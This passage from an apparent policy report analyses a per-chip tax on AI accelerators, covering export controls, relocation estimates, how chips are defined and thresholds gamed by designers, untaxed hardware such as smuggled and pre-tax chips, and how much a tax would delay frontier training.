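Chips already abroad are covered too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the limit to a restricted company, and that sites already doing so have 90 days to get one. This kind of control keeps applying to a chip for years after its sale, which a tax at import or purchase can't do.

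Under the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final recipient or user has its headquarters in the United States. If the US developer owned the Malaysian data centre, the shipment would qualify for that exception. If the developer rented it from a Malaysian owner, the exception would depend on whether the tenant counts as the user, and a cautious supplier would probably apply for a licence.

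Exempt shipments still have to appear in monthly reports that list the parties, the destination, the number of chips and their performance. Those reports would be useful for a compute threshold or a tax on designers, since they would show which American companies were building up computing power in those countries. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

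Congress has several related bills before it:

- The Remote Access Security Act would put rented computing under the export-control system. The House had passed it by November 2026, but the Senate hadn't.
- The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, as IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes.
- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict both chip sales to China and remote access by Chinese firms.
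- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

The last two came closest to becoming law. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. She wrote that the ban on selling the best chips to China would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent.

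Nvidia has added its own limit and will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Because this limit is a percentage, a cloud company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers and still comply. That is about 65 times the number at which BIS requires a licence.

### How much investment would move?

Two industry-aligned organisations argue that taxing AI computing would drive investment out of the United States. They are the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Only the CCIA gives an estimate.

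CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) considers what would happen if the 25% tariff lost its data-centre exemption and also covered servers. The calculation has three parts:

1. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending, and the United States imports about 80% of it. Multiplying those shares by 25% gives an effective tax of 15.6% on each dollar of investment.
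2. CCIA takes planned US investment of about $2.25 trillion for 2026–2030 and divides it among large companies that pay from their own cash (60%), developers that borrow heavily (30%) and everybody else (10%).
3. It assumes that the tax would affect 10%, 40% and 20% of investment in those groups. The weighted total is 6% + 12% + 2%, or 20%, which is $450 billion.

The $450 billion covers projects that companies would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad. CCIA doesn't estimate relocation separately, and it discusses foreign alternatives such as Canada, Ireland and the Gulf mainly for the smallest group, whose affected investment is $45 billion.

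The result also depends heavily on the rates CCIA assumed. If the tax affected 20% of the heavily indebted projects instead of 40%, the total would fall from $450 billion to $315 billion. CCIA reasonably supports the 40% by comparing the tax with those projects' expected returns, but it has no data from a similar tax.

A $5,000 tax per chip would be smaller. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the data centres and servers cost about $65,000 per chip, so the tax would add less than 8%. CCIA estimates that a 10% tariff, which adds 6.2% to costs, would cancel or delay about a tenth of planned investment. Even on CCIA's assumptions, a $5,000 tax at the US border would cancel or delay only a little more than a tenth.

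ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a US tax would move AI development abroad without slowing it worldwide. It cites data-centre investment in Brazil and Mexico and the United Arab Emirates' ambitions. But ITIF also says companies are already looking abroad because of state and federal opposition to data centres at home. This shows that companies can move, but not how many would move because of a tax.

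ITIF's objection is strongest against taxes on US imports, domestic sales or data-centre electricity, which a company can avoid by building data centres in Mexico. It is much weaker against a tax on chip factories or chip designers, because Nvidia's price would include the tax in both Mexico and Texas, so moving the data centre would not avoid it.

Moving training abroad also has to save enough to be worthwhile. The tax adds $0.11 to an hour of chip time that costs about $2. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses around 1.4 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity also costs $0.11 an hour. If electricity abroad cost twice as much, the extra expense would cancel the tax saving.

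Electricity also matters, though mainly for the largest runs. The 16,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months need about 22 megawatts, which many countries could supply. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 160,000 H100s to finish in three months, and they would need more than 220 megawatts. Few places can connect a new site of that size quickly, and the United States often can't, so power shortages can also push companies abroad.

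Export licences are a firmer limit. Brazil, which ITIF names as a destination, is now one of the five countries where suppliers need a licence unless the recipient or user is American. A US company that builds there must still report to the US government every month. Moving lets it avoid an American import tax, but it remains under American oversight while it depends on American-designed chips.

### Taxing the data centre instead

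Senator Ron Wyden's proposal instead taxes the operators of data centres in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper from August 2026, suggests a low single-digit tax on their gross receipts. The staff were more concerned about companies hiding receipts than about companies moving abroad.

A company that owns a data centre and uses all of it has no outside customers, so it has no receipts to tax. One that rents computing to a business it partly owns could charge an artificially low price. To deal with both cases, the white paper proposes taxing the operator on its actual receipts or a calculated minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum would be the data centre's costs, including part of the cost of its assets, plus a profit margin.

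Suppose a data centre has $800 million in yearly costs and the government assumes a 20% margin on them, so it treats the centre's receipts as at least $960 million. If the centre charges a related company only $500 million, a 3% tax comes to $28.8 million instead of $15 million.

The minimum would apply to operators with more than, for example, $25 billion in data-centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that sells more than half of its services to a single customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres. The operator would owe the tax even when the minimum applied because of the customer's size. The rule creates a new reason to split, because a large customer could try to take 49% of several data centres instead of 100% of one. However, the staff would also look for financing and guarantees that amount to control.

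None of this covers the chip in Malaysia. The white paper leaves foreign data centres for further consideration and suggests that America's lead in infrastructure and other non-tax barriers might stop companies from moving. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the proposal could therefore drive investment overseas. They work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on particular industries. They add that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of an operator's profit if it keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, and twice its profit if it keeps only $2.

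Under the white paper's proposal, if an operator claimed that its orbiting data centre was foreign, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments to it. Congress could apply the same rule to data centres in Malaysia. A developer that rents an H100 there for $2 an hour pays $17,520 a year, so a 3% withholding tax would raise about $526 a year, or $2,600 over five years. But a developer that owned its Malaysian data centre would make no rental payments, so Congress would also need something like the calculated minimum for foreign sites.

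### Agreement among chip-producing countries

Taxing chips at the factory would require far fewer countries to cooperate than taxing data centres. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. If it taxed every accelerator, companies in Malaysia, Texas and Abu Dhabi would pay more, and no other government would have to inspect anything.

A tax in Taiwan alone would give Nvidia a strong reason to order from factories elsewhere. According to CCIA, production at TSMC's Arizona plant costs 50% more than in Taiwan, and Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year. At that margin, a $30,000 chip would cost Nvidia about $7,500. Even if all of that cost rose by half, the increase would be $3,750, less than a $5,000 tax. Arizona can't replace Taiwan soon, but TSMC expects the state to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity once it finishes building there. The United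 States would therefore eventually have to charge the same tax.

South Korea would be the next country to include, since it has advanced factories and supplies most of the fast memory in AI chips. Together, the three countries could tax nearly all advanced accelerators made outside China. They would need a common rate and a rule against taxing a chip twice when one country makes the processor and another adds the memory. Importing countries could help by charging the full tax on any chip that arrived without proof of payment, so a factory in a fourth country would have no tax advantage in those markets.

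Dividing the revenue would be the hardest part to negotiate. A $5,000 tax on a million chips would raise $5 billion, and under a factory tax most of it would go to Taiwan, although American companies would bear much of the cost. Washington seems unlikely to accept this, since it has spent 2026 pressing Taiwan to move production to the United States. It could instead collect the money itself by taxing American chip designers, which would require no treaty and would still cover the chip in Malaysia.

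Neither approach would cover accelerators that Chinese companies design and make in China. A developer could avoid the tax by using these chips in any country that didn't charge it at import, but they would be slower or in shorter supply.

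## Which hardware would a per-chip tax miss?

The tax calculations so far assumed that the tax covers every chip in a training run. In practice, a legislature would have to define a taxable chip, and any hardware outside the definition would become cheaper to train on. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum think tank, asks how anyone would identify one robot or one token, and warns that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base. Accelerators are easier to define than most things in AI because they are physical objects that somebody makes and sells, but it isn't always obvious what counts as one.

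### What counts as one chip

Nvidia has counted the chips in the same product in two ways. In 2025 it announced a server rack called Vera Rubin NVL144, named after the 144 large pieces of silicon inside it. By early 2026 it was calling the rack NVL72, counting instead the 72 packages that each hold two of those pieces. A tax of $5,000 per chip would come to $720,000 per rack on the first count and $360,000 on the second.

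If the law counts packages, the tax on a given amount of computing falls as packages get faster. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), so a $5,000 tax comes to $5.06 per TFLOP/s. On a B200, rated at 2,250 TFLOP/s, it comes to $2.22. A developer that needs the computing power of 16,000 H100s could buy about 7,000 B200s and pay $35 million in tax rather than $80 million.

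The extreme case is a wafer-scale processor, which uses almost a whole disc of silicon as one chip. The WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is about 21.5 cm square and has 57 times the area of an H100's main piece of silicon. Cerebras advertises 125,000 TFLOP/s, but that figure seems to apply only when the processor can skip most multiplications by zero. The table uses a tenth of that figure and includes a gaming card for comparison.

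| Processor | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | $5,000 flat tax, per TFLOP/s | Tax at $5.06 per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 210 | $23.80 | $1,060 |
| H100 | 989 | $5.06 | $5,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | $2.22 | $11,400 |
| WSE-3 | 12,500 (assumed) | $0.40 | $63,000 |

A flat tax would therefore favour Cerebras over Nvidia, and Nvidia's new chips over its old ones, for reasons unrelated to policy. The tax per unit of compute would also fall as chips improved, unless the legislature kept raising the rate.

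### Taxing speed or taxing price

A tax on speed avoids this problem because it rises in proportion to computing power, however the silicon is packaged. The law would have to specify the arithmetic precision at which speed is measured and exclude advertised speeds that rely on skipping zeros. It should also count any parts of a chip that the seller could switch on later.

Peak speed is an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip can serve eight times as many requests from AI agents as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The GB300's peak speed is only about 2.5 times as high, and much of the remaining difference comes from memory and faster links between chips. A tax based on peak speed would therefore fall lightly on chips built for answering questions. It would suit large training runs better because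 they depend more on peak speed.

A tax set as a share of a chip's price needs no technical definitions, but buyers would pay different amounts of tax for the same computing power. Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 and the tax is a sixth of the price, or $5,000. According to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought 2.33 times as much computing power when spent on a GB300 as on an H100 or H200, and 5.88 times as much when spent on Google's TPU v6e. A buyer who wanted the computing power of one H100 would therefore pay about $2,150 in tax on GB300s and about $850 on TPUs.

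Part of the TPU's advantage comes from the way Google buys it. Google designs the chip and pays partners such as Broadcom to supply it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts that payment as the price. Nvidia's price also includes Nvidia's profit. If Google paid $10,000 for a chip it could sell for $25,000, a one-sixth tax would be about $1,700 on the payment and $4,200 on the sale price. Taxing the payment would give companies another reason to design their own chips.

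Google's and Amazon's chips are too large a part of the market to ignore. Based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, they made up about 26% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* equates to 2 million H100s. A flat tax of $5,000 per chip would raise $4 billion on those TPUs, and a tax based on speed, at $5,000 per H100 equivalent, would raise $10 billion.

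American excise law already treats a manufacturer's own use of a taxable product as a sale, and lets the tax authority construct a price where no market price exists. Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers, such as Anthropic, would help the authority set a price for the TPUs Google uses itself. But a tax based on a chip's speed would not require a price, which seems reason enough to prefer it.

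### A minimum speed brings back the notch

Any version of the tax needs a minimum speed, because phones and laptops also contain processors for AI arithmetic. If the law taxed only chips of 300 TFLOP/s or more, a developer could avoid the whole $80 million tax by replacing 16,000 H100s with about 53,000 chips that each run just below the minimum. The extra chips would need more servers and links, so the switch wouldn't always save money, but chip designers would know what speed to stay under.

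US export controls show how quickly a chip designer can respond. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing speed but a slower link to other chips. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

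| Chip | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Link (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 |

The slower links did little to stop serious training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS dropped the condition about links in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. In case Chinese companies bought many small chips instead of a few large ones, the new rule also restricted some chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they had a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of its computing power disabled,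 so its density was also low. The US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and eased that restriction in July. By April, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

A tax is a much weaker incentive than a ban. Those H20s had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so their buyers paid roughly $82,000 for the equivalent of one H100, when an H100 cost perhaps $30,000. They paid that much because they couldn't legally buy anything better. A developer who could buy either chip would choose H20s to avoid a tax only if the tax on an H100 exceeded about $52,000.

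Nvidia could design a better chip for staying below a tax minimum than the H20, which it designed for the export rules. The H20 was expensive for its speed because it wasted silicon, whereas a small chip built to run just below the minimum would waste none. A legislature could copy the export rules' density test to catch such chips. It could also set the minimum at around 100 TFLOP/s, which is still far above anything in a phone. It shouldn't exempt the first 100 TFLOP/s of every chip, because computing spread across many small chips would then escape most of the tax.

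### Gaming cards

A low minimum would make the tax apply to gaming cards, which use much the same technology as accelerators. At $5.06 per TFLOP/s, the tax on an RTX 5090, which has a list price of about $2,000, would be $1,060. A flat tax of $5,000 would more than triple its price. Gamers would object, and a legislature would probably exempt the cards.

The exemption would cover hardware that people already use for AI. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found sellers on Chinese social media openly advertising the RTX 5090 alongside the H100 and H200. Nvidia has also redesigned a gaming card in response to export rules. The older RTX 4090 scored about 5,300 under those rules, so in December 2023 Nvidia released the 4090 D for China, with a score of about 4,700.

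But gaming cards already cost much less than accelerators per unit of rated performance, and the largest developers still don't train on them. A 5090 costs about $9.50 per TFLOP/s and a $30,000 H100 costs about $30. A $5,000 tax would raise the H100's figure to about $35, which barely changes the comparison. The 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100, and it lacks the fast direct links that accelerators use. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software also forbids most use in data centres. The tax wouldn't remove these obstacles, though some developers might work around them if it were much higher.

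### Chips installed before the tax

The largest gap at the start would be hardware that companies already own. Epoch AI measures this hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million at the end of 2025.

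There are two ways to bring that estimate forward to the end of 2026:

1. The total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports. At that rate, 20 million becomes 52 million.
2. Voronoi's figures imply shipments of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, companies would add 33 million H100e during 2026, for a total of 53 million.

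A tax that began in January 2027 would therefore miss about 50 million H100e. The two methods aren't independent, because they both use Epoch AI's data. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 35 million or as high as 75 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this probably makes little difference because so much of the stock is new.

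At $5,000 per H100e, the tax on 50 million H100e would have been $250 billion. When Congress raises an excise tax, it sometimes also charges a "floor-stocks" tax on goods that dealers hold for sale, but that wouldn't cover chips already running in data centres. A one-off charge on installed chips would be easier to collect than it sounds, because five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. These companies would resist it fiercely because they bought the chips under different rules.

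Even without such a charge, the exempt share would shrink quickly. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the old chips would make up 38% of it by the end of 2027 and 15% a year later. Slower growth would make the gap last longer.

Second-hand chips mostly don't add to this total. A used accelerator either was taxed when first sold or belongs to the pre-tax stock, which is already counted. Resale still matters because it lets a company that owned no chips before the tax buy untaxed ones, although sellers who know that new chips cost $5,000 more will raise their prices. A country that taxes imports should also cover used chips in its law, or foreign owners could sell theirs into the country tax-free. There are apparently no good figures on how many accelerators are resold.

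### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on smuggling concerns chips that went to China in breach of export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100e in all, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10% to 80%.

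Earlier estimates overlap with this one. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, so his estimate is not a separate check. Trade records are more independent. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling.

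Smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily escape a per-chip tax. In the largest alleged schemes, Nvidia sold the chips through ordinary sales and smugglers diverted them later. If the US government taxed chip designers, or Taiwan taxed factories, the tax would be due before the smugglers got the chips. Smuggling would avoid the tax only if a government collected it at the border the smugglers cross, or refunded it on exports.

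Smugglers would also earn less from avoiding the tax than they do from avoiding the export ban. Epoch AI says black-market prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a mark-up of $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 server chip. Smugglers avoiding a $5,000 tax could earn at most $5,000 per chip. If the tax rose to $20,000, they could earn about as much as they did from smuggling hundreds of thousands of chips into China. However, large American developers would have far more to lose by buying smuggled hardware than Chinese companies do, since selling these chips isn't illegal within China.

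### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It wasn't yet law in early December 2026, but it is likely to pass because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Eastland notes Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and a signal whose travel time shows roughly where a chip is. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare.

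The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia largely settled the question at the end of November, when it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Nvidia's location-tracking software.

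CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the signal can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Tracking could therefore work on chips that are already installed, which would help a government that wanted to tax every chip in use each year. But the bill wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of them are, and it wouldn't require any owner to report how a chip is used.

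### How large a run could untaxed hardware support?

The gaps respond differently to time and to the tax rate, and they could support training runs of very different sizes.

| Untaxed hardware | As years pass | If the tax rises | Largest likely run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed before the tax | shrinks | no change, apart from more buying in advance | frontier, for about two years |
| Chips designed below a minimum speed | grows as new designs arrive | grows | possibly frontier |
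| Gaming cards | grows with sales | grows | well below frontier |
| Smuggled chips | grows unless tracking improves | grows | depends on how many reach one buyer |

Gaming cards would struggle to train a model near the frontier. A thousand RTX 5090s at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in six months, an eighth of the European threshold. In principle, 75,000 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, but they would have to train one large model with little memory per card and slow links between cards.

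The size of the training run that smuggled chips could support depends on how many reach one buyer. Many of the reported sales inside China are small, and Epoch AI cites one order of 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, just over the European threshold. But two large alleged schemes, one involving Supermicro servers and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's list of documented cases. The Supermicro scheme involved the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, and one owner with all of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. However, the indictment describes a network of brokers, so the chips may have gone to many buyers.

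Chips bought before the tax are more than enough for a frontier run, because their owners already hold them in large clusters. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had devoted all of them to one run at 40% utilisation, it would have matched Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days. A tax on new chips would not have raised the hardware cost of that run.

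But frontier runs would soon outgrow the old hardware. Epoch AI reports that their training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that continued from Grok 4 in July 2025, a 100-day run would need about 3.7 million H100e in mid-2027, which a few companies could assemble from chips they already owned. By mid-2028 it would need 18 million, over a third of all the untaxed chips in the world, and by mid-2029 more than all of them. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still need only 16,000 H100s for six months, so developers could keep crossing that threshold on untaxed hardware for as long as the old chips worked.

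## Does a tax that is hard to avoid slow frontier training?

Even if a legislature made it impossible to train on untaxed chips, developers could still pay the tax and train the same models as before. Whether they would depends mostly on how large the tax is compared with the other costs of training, and on how much the models are worth to them.

### The tax as a share of a training run

Renting H100s at $2 an hour for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. A tax of $5,000 per chip adds about $7.9 million to that, or about 6%, and a tax of $25,000 per chip adds almost $40 million, or a little over 28%.

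The $2 rent is now too low. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, though the two measures use different data and aren't directly comparable. Amazon's cloud business charged $5.97 in October for H100s that customers reserve in blocks, up from $5.19 in August, according to Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*

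| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $5,000 tax adds | $25,000 tax adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed earlier) | $139 million | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $190 million | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| $3.53 (advertised) | $245 million | 3.2% | 16.2% |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | $415 million | 1.9% | 9.6% |

Chip rents have recently risen by more than either tax would add. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A tax of about $28,500 per chip would add the same $0.65 an hour. Chips for rent at short notice were still sold out, which shows that many customers were willing to pay the higher price. It doesn't prove that a tax of that size would have had no effect, because rents rose as a result of more people wanting chips.

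### Who bears the tax when chips are scarce

These percentages hold only if the tax raises rents by its full amount. During a chip shortage, it might hardly raise them. If factories are already making as many chips as they can, the rent depends on what customers will pay for that fixed number of chips, and a tax on the seller doesn't make customers willing to pay more.

Suppose a cloud company would pay up to $40,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells for $30,000. With a $5,000 tax, the chip costs $35,000, so the company still buys it and rents it to a developer at the same market price. The tax reduces the company's profit, or Nvidia's if Nvidia cuts its price to keep the customer. The developer still trains the same model.

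Conditions in 2026 looked much like this. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investor Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen 35% since January for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Nebius, a cloud company with an interest in reporting strong demand, expected to sell all the data-centre capacity it would open in 2027, according to 고 in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

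A shortage is temporary, and lower profits could eventually lead companies to build fewer chip factories and data centres. The effect on training would then depend on how much less compute developers buy when its price rises.

### How demand responds to price

There is apparently no good estimate of how frontier developers' demand for training compute responds to its price. The available measurements are of demand for tokens, which customers buy from existing models.

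Economists measure buyers' response to a price rise as a price elasticity, the percentage fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies may offer the same model. Comparing day-to-day price changes among those companies gave an elasticity just above one. But a customer can respond to one company's price rise by switching to another that offers the same model. A chip tax would raise costs for all of them, so the overall response should be smaller, at least in the short run. The companies may also change their prices because demand has changed, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of price on demand.

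Other evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* suggests that demand responds strongly to price, because token prices fell 40% after the end of June 2026 while the 1% of enterprises that spend the most on AI increased that spending per employee by about 50% in July. If both figures described the same customers, those customers were buying 2.5 times as many tokens. But the figures come from different datasets, and companies were adopting AI quickly for reasons besides price.

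An elasticity of one is therefore only a working assumption, but it allows a rough estimate of the delay. By Epoch AI's estimate, frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If a tax multiplies the price of compute by p and developers buy 1/p as much, the time that growth needs to make up the loss is:

delay in years = ln(p) / ln(5)

At the $2.74 rent, a tax of $5,000 per H100 delays frontier training by about nine days, and a $25,000 tax delays it by about six weeks. A $120,000 tax would double the price and delay training by about five months. Each delay happens once, and training compute then grows as fast as before unless the government keeps raising the tax.

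A one-year delay would require compute to cost five times as much, which means a tax of about $480,000 on a $30,000 chip. Elasticities measured at today's prices are not reliable that far above them. A tax that high would also give developers far more reason to use the gaps in the tax base.

### Would the leading developers pay?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and related equipment, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Westenberg. In the third quarter they spent $208.7 billion, or $7.9 million about every five minutes.

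That comparison flatters the tax, because these companies would pay it on every chip they buy and not only on the chips for one run. Extending Epoch AI's figures suggested that the world would add the equivalent of 33 million H100s in 2026. If the four companies bought half of them, a tax of $5,000 per H100 equivalent would cost them about $83 billion, or 12% of their planned spending. (The share is higher than the 4% to 6% above because newer chips provide more speed per dollar, so a tax based on speed is larger relative to their price.)

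I think they would pay this tax and carry on, with somewhat fewer chips. Their planned spending rose by about $290 billion in a year, more than three times the tax. But a rate of $25,000 would cost them more than $400 billion and nearly double the cost of a data centre full of GB300s.

Companies that rely on borrowing are less able to absorb the tax. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok, secured $40 billion of debt for chips and data centres. At $65,000 per chip, including its share of the building and servers, that pays for about 615,000 chips. If each chip were a GB300, with 2.5 times the speed of an H100, the tax would be $12,500 per chip and the same loan would pay for about 516,000, or 16% fewer. A company with plenty of cash could cover the tax from its profits and buy the same number of chips. The tax might therefore reduce competition more than it slows the leader.

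In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe a conflict between using a tax to slow AI and using it to raise money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They add that a tax on training compute would raise less as training became more efficient.

### Everyone else who uses the same chips

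A frontier run uses only a small part of the world's chips. Taxing 33 million H100 equivalents at $5,000 each would raise $165 billion. A run the size of Grok 4's would account for about $40 million of that, less than 0.03%. A hundred such runs would account for only 2% or 3%. The rest would fall on experiments, smaller models, scientific work and answering customers' questions.

The tax would add about $790 to a university group's cost of training a model with 10^22 FLOP, even though that is only a ten-thousandth of the compute at which the American thresholds apply. It would add about half a cent per million tokens generated to a company's cost of answering questions with a model like Kimi K2.5, or five cents if its chips worked at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. These sums are small, but they are the same share of the chips' cost as the tax on a frontier run. The Yale economist Pascual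 Restrepo has warned that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS.

A tax charged at the same rate to everyone can reduce some buyers' use more than others'. In the OpenRouter data, companies with important tasks keep paying high prices, while hobbyists and software developers building and testing products move quickly to cheaper models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) similarly describes independent developers and small teams as the most price-sensitive customers, though it offers no measurements. If chip buyers behave the same way, most of the reduction in chip use would come from people who are far from training frontier models.

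### Taxing the hardware or taxing its use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments should raise money if AI reduces the income people earn from work. Their Brookings working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, is the source of the distinction that Albrecht borrowed between taxing the stock of hardware and taxing the flow of what it produces. (Brookings discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.)

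A per-chip tax is a tax on the stock of chips, so it makes equipment more expensive for a drug company and a chatbot company alike. A tax on the flow of tokens could work like VAT and apply only to final use. Someone paying for a chatbot to plan a holiday would be taxed, while the drug company could reclaim the tax on tokens it used for research. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the tax on tokens while people remain the main consumers, because it raises money without discouraging investment. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of taxing compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

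The paper recommends almost the opposite of what someone worried about frontier training would want. A training run isn't final consumption, so a VAT-style tax on AI services wouldn't apply to it directly. Where the paper considers a compute tax, it recommends exempting AI development.

They see a larger role for taxing compute in a later stage, when AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce. In their simplest model of that stage, the best yearly tax rate on the AI's capital is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. More patient societies should tax less, so that the capital can grow and support more consumption later. Even at this stage, the purpose of the tax is to share the gains from AI, and slower growth is an unwanted side effect.

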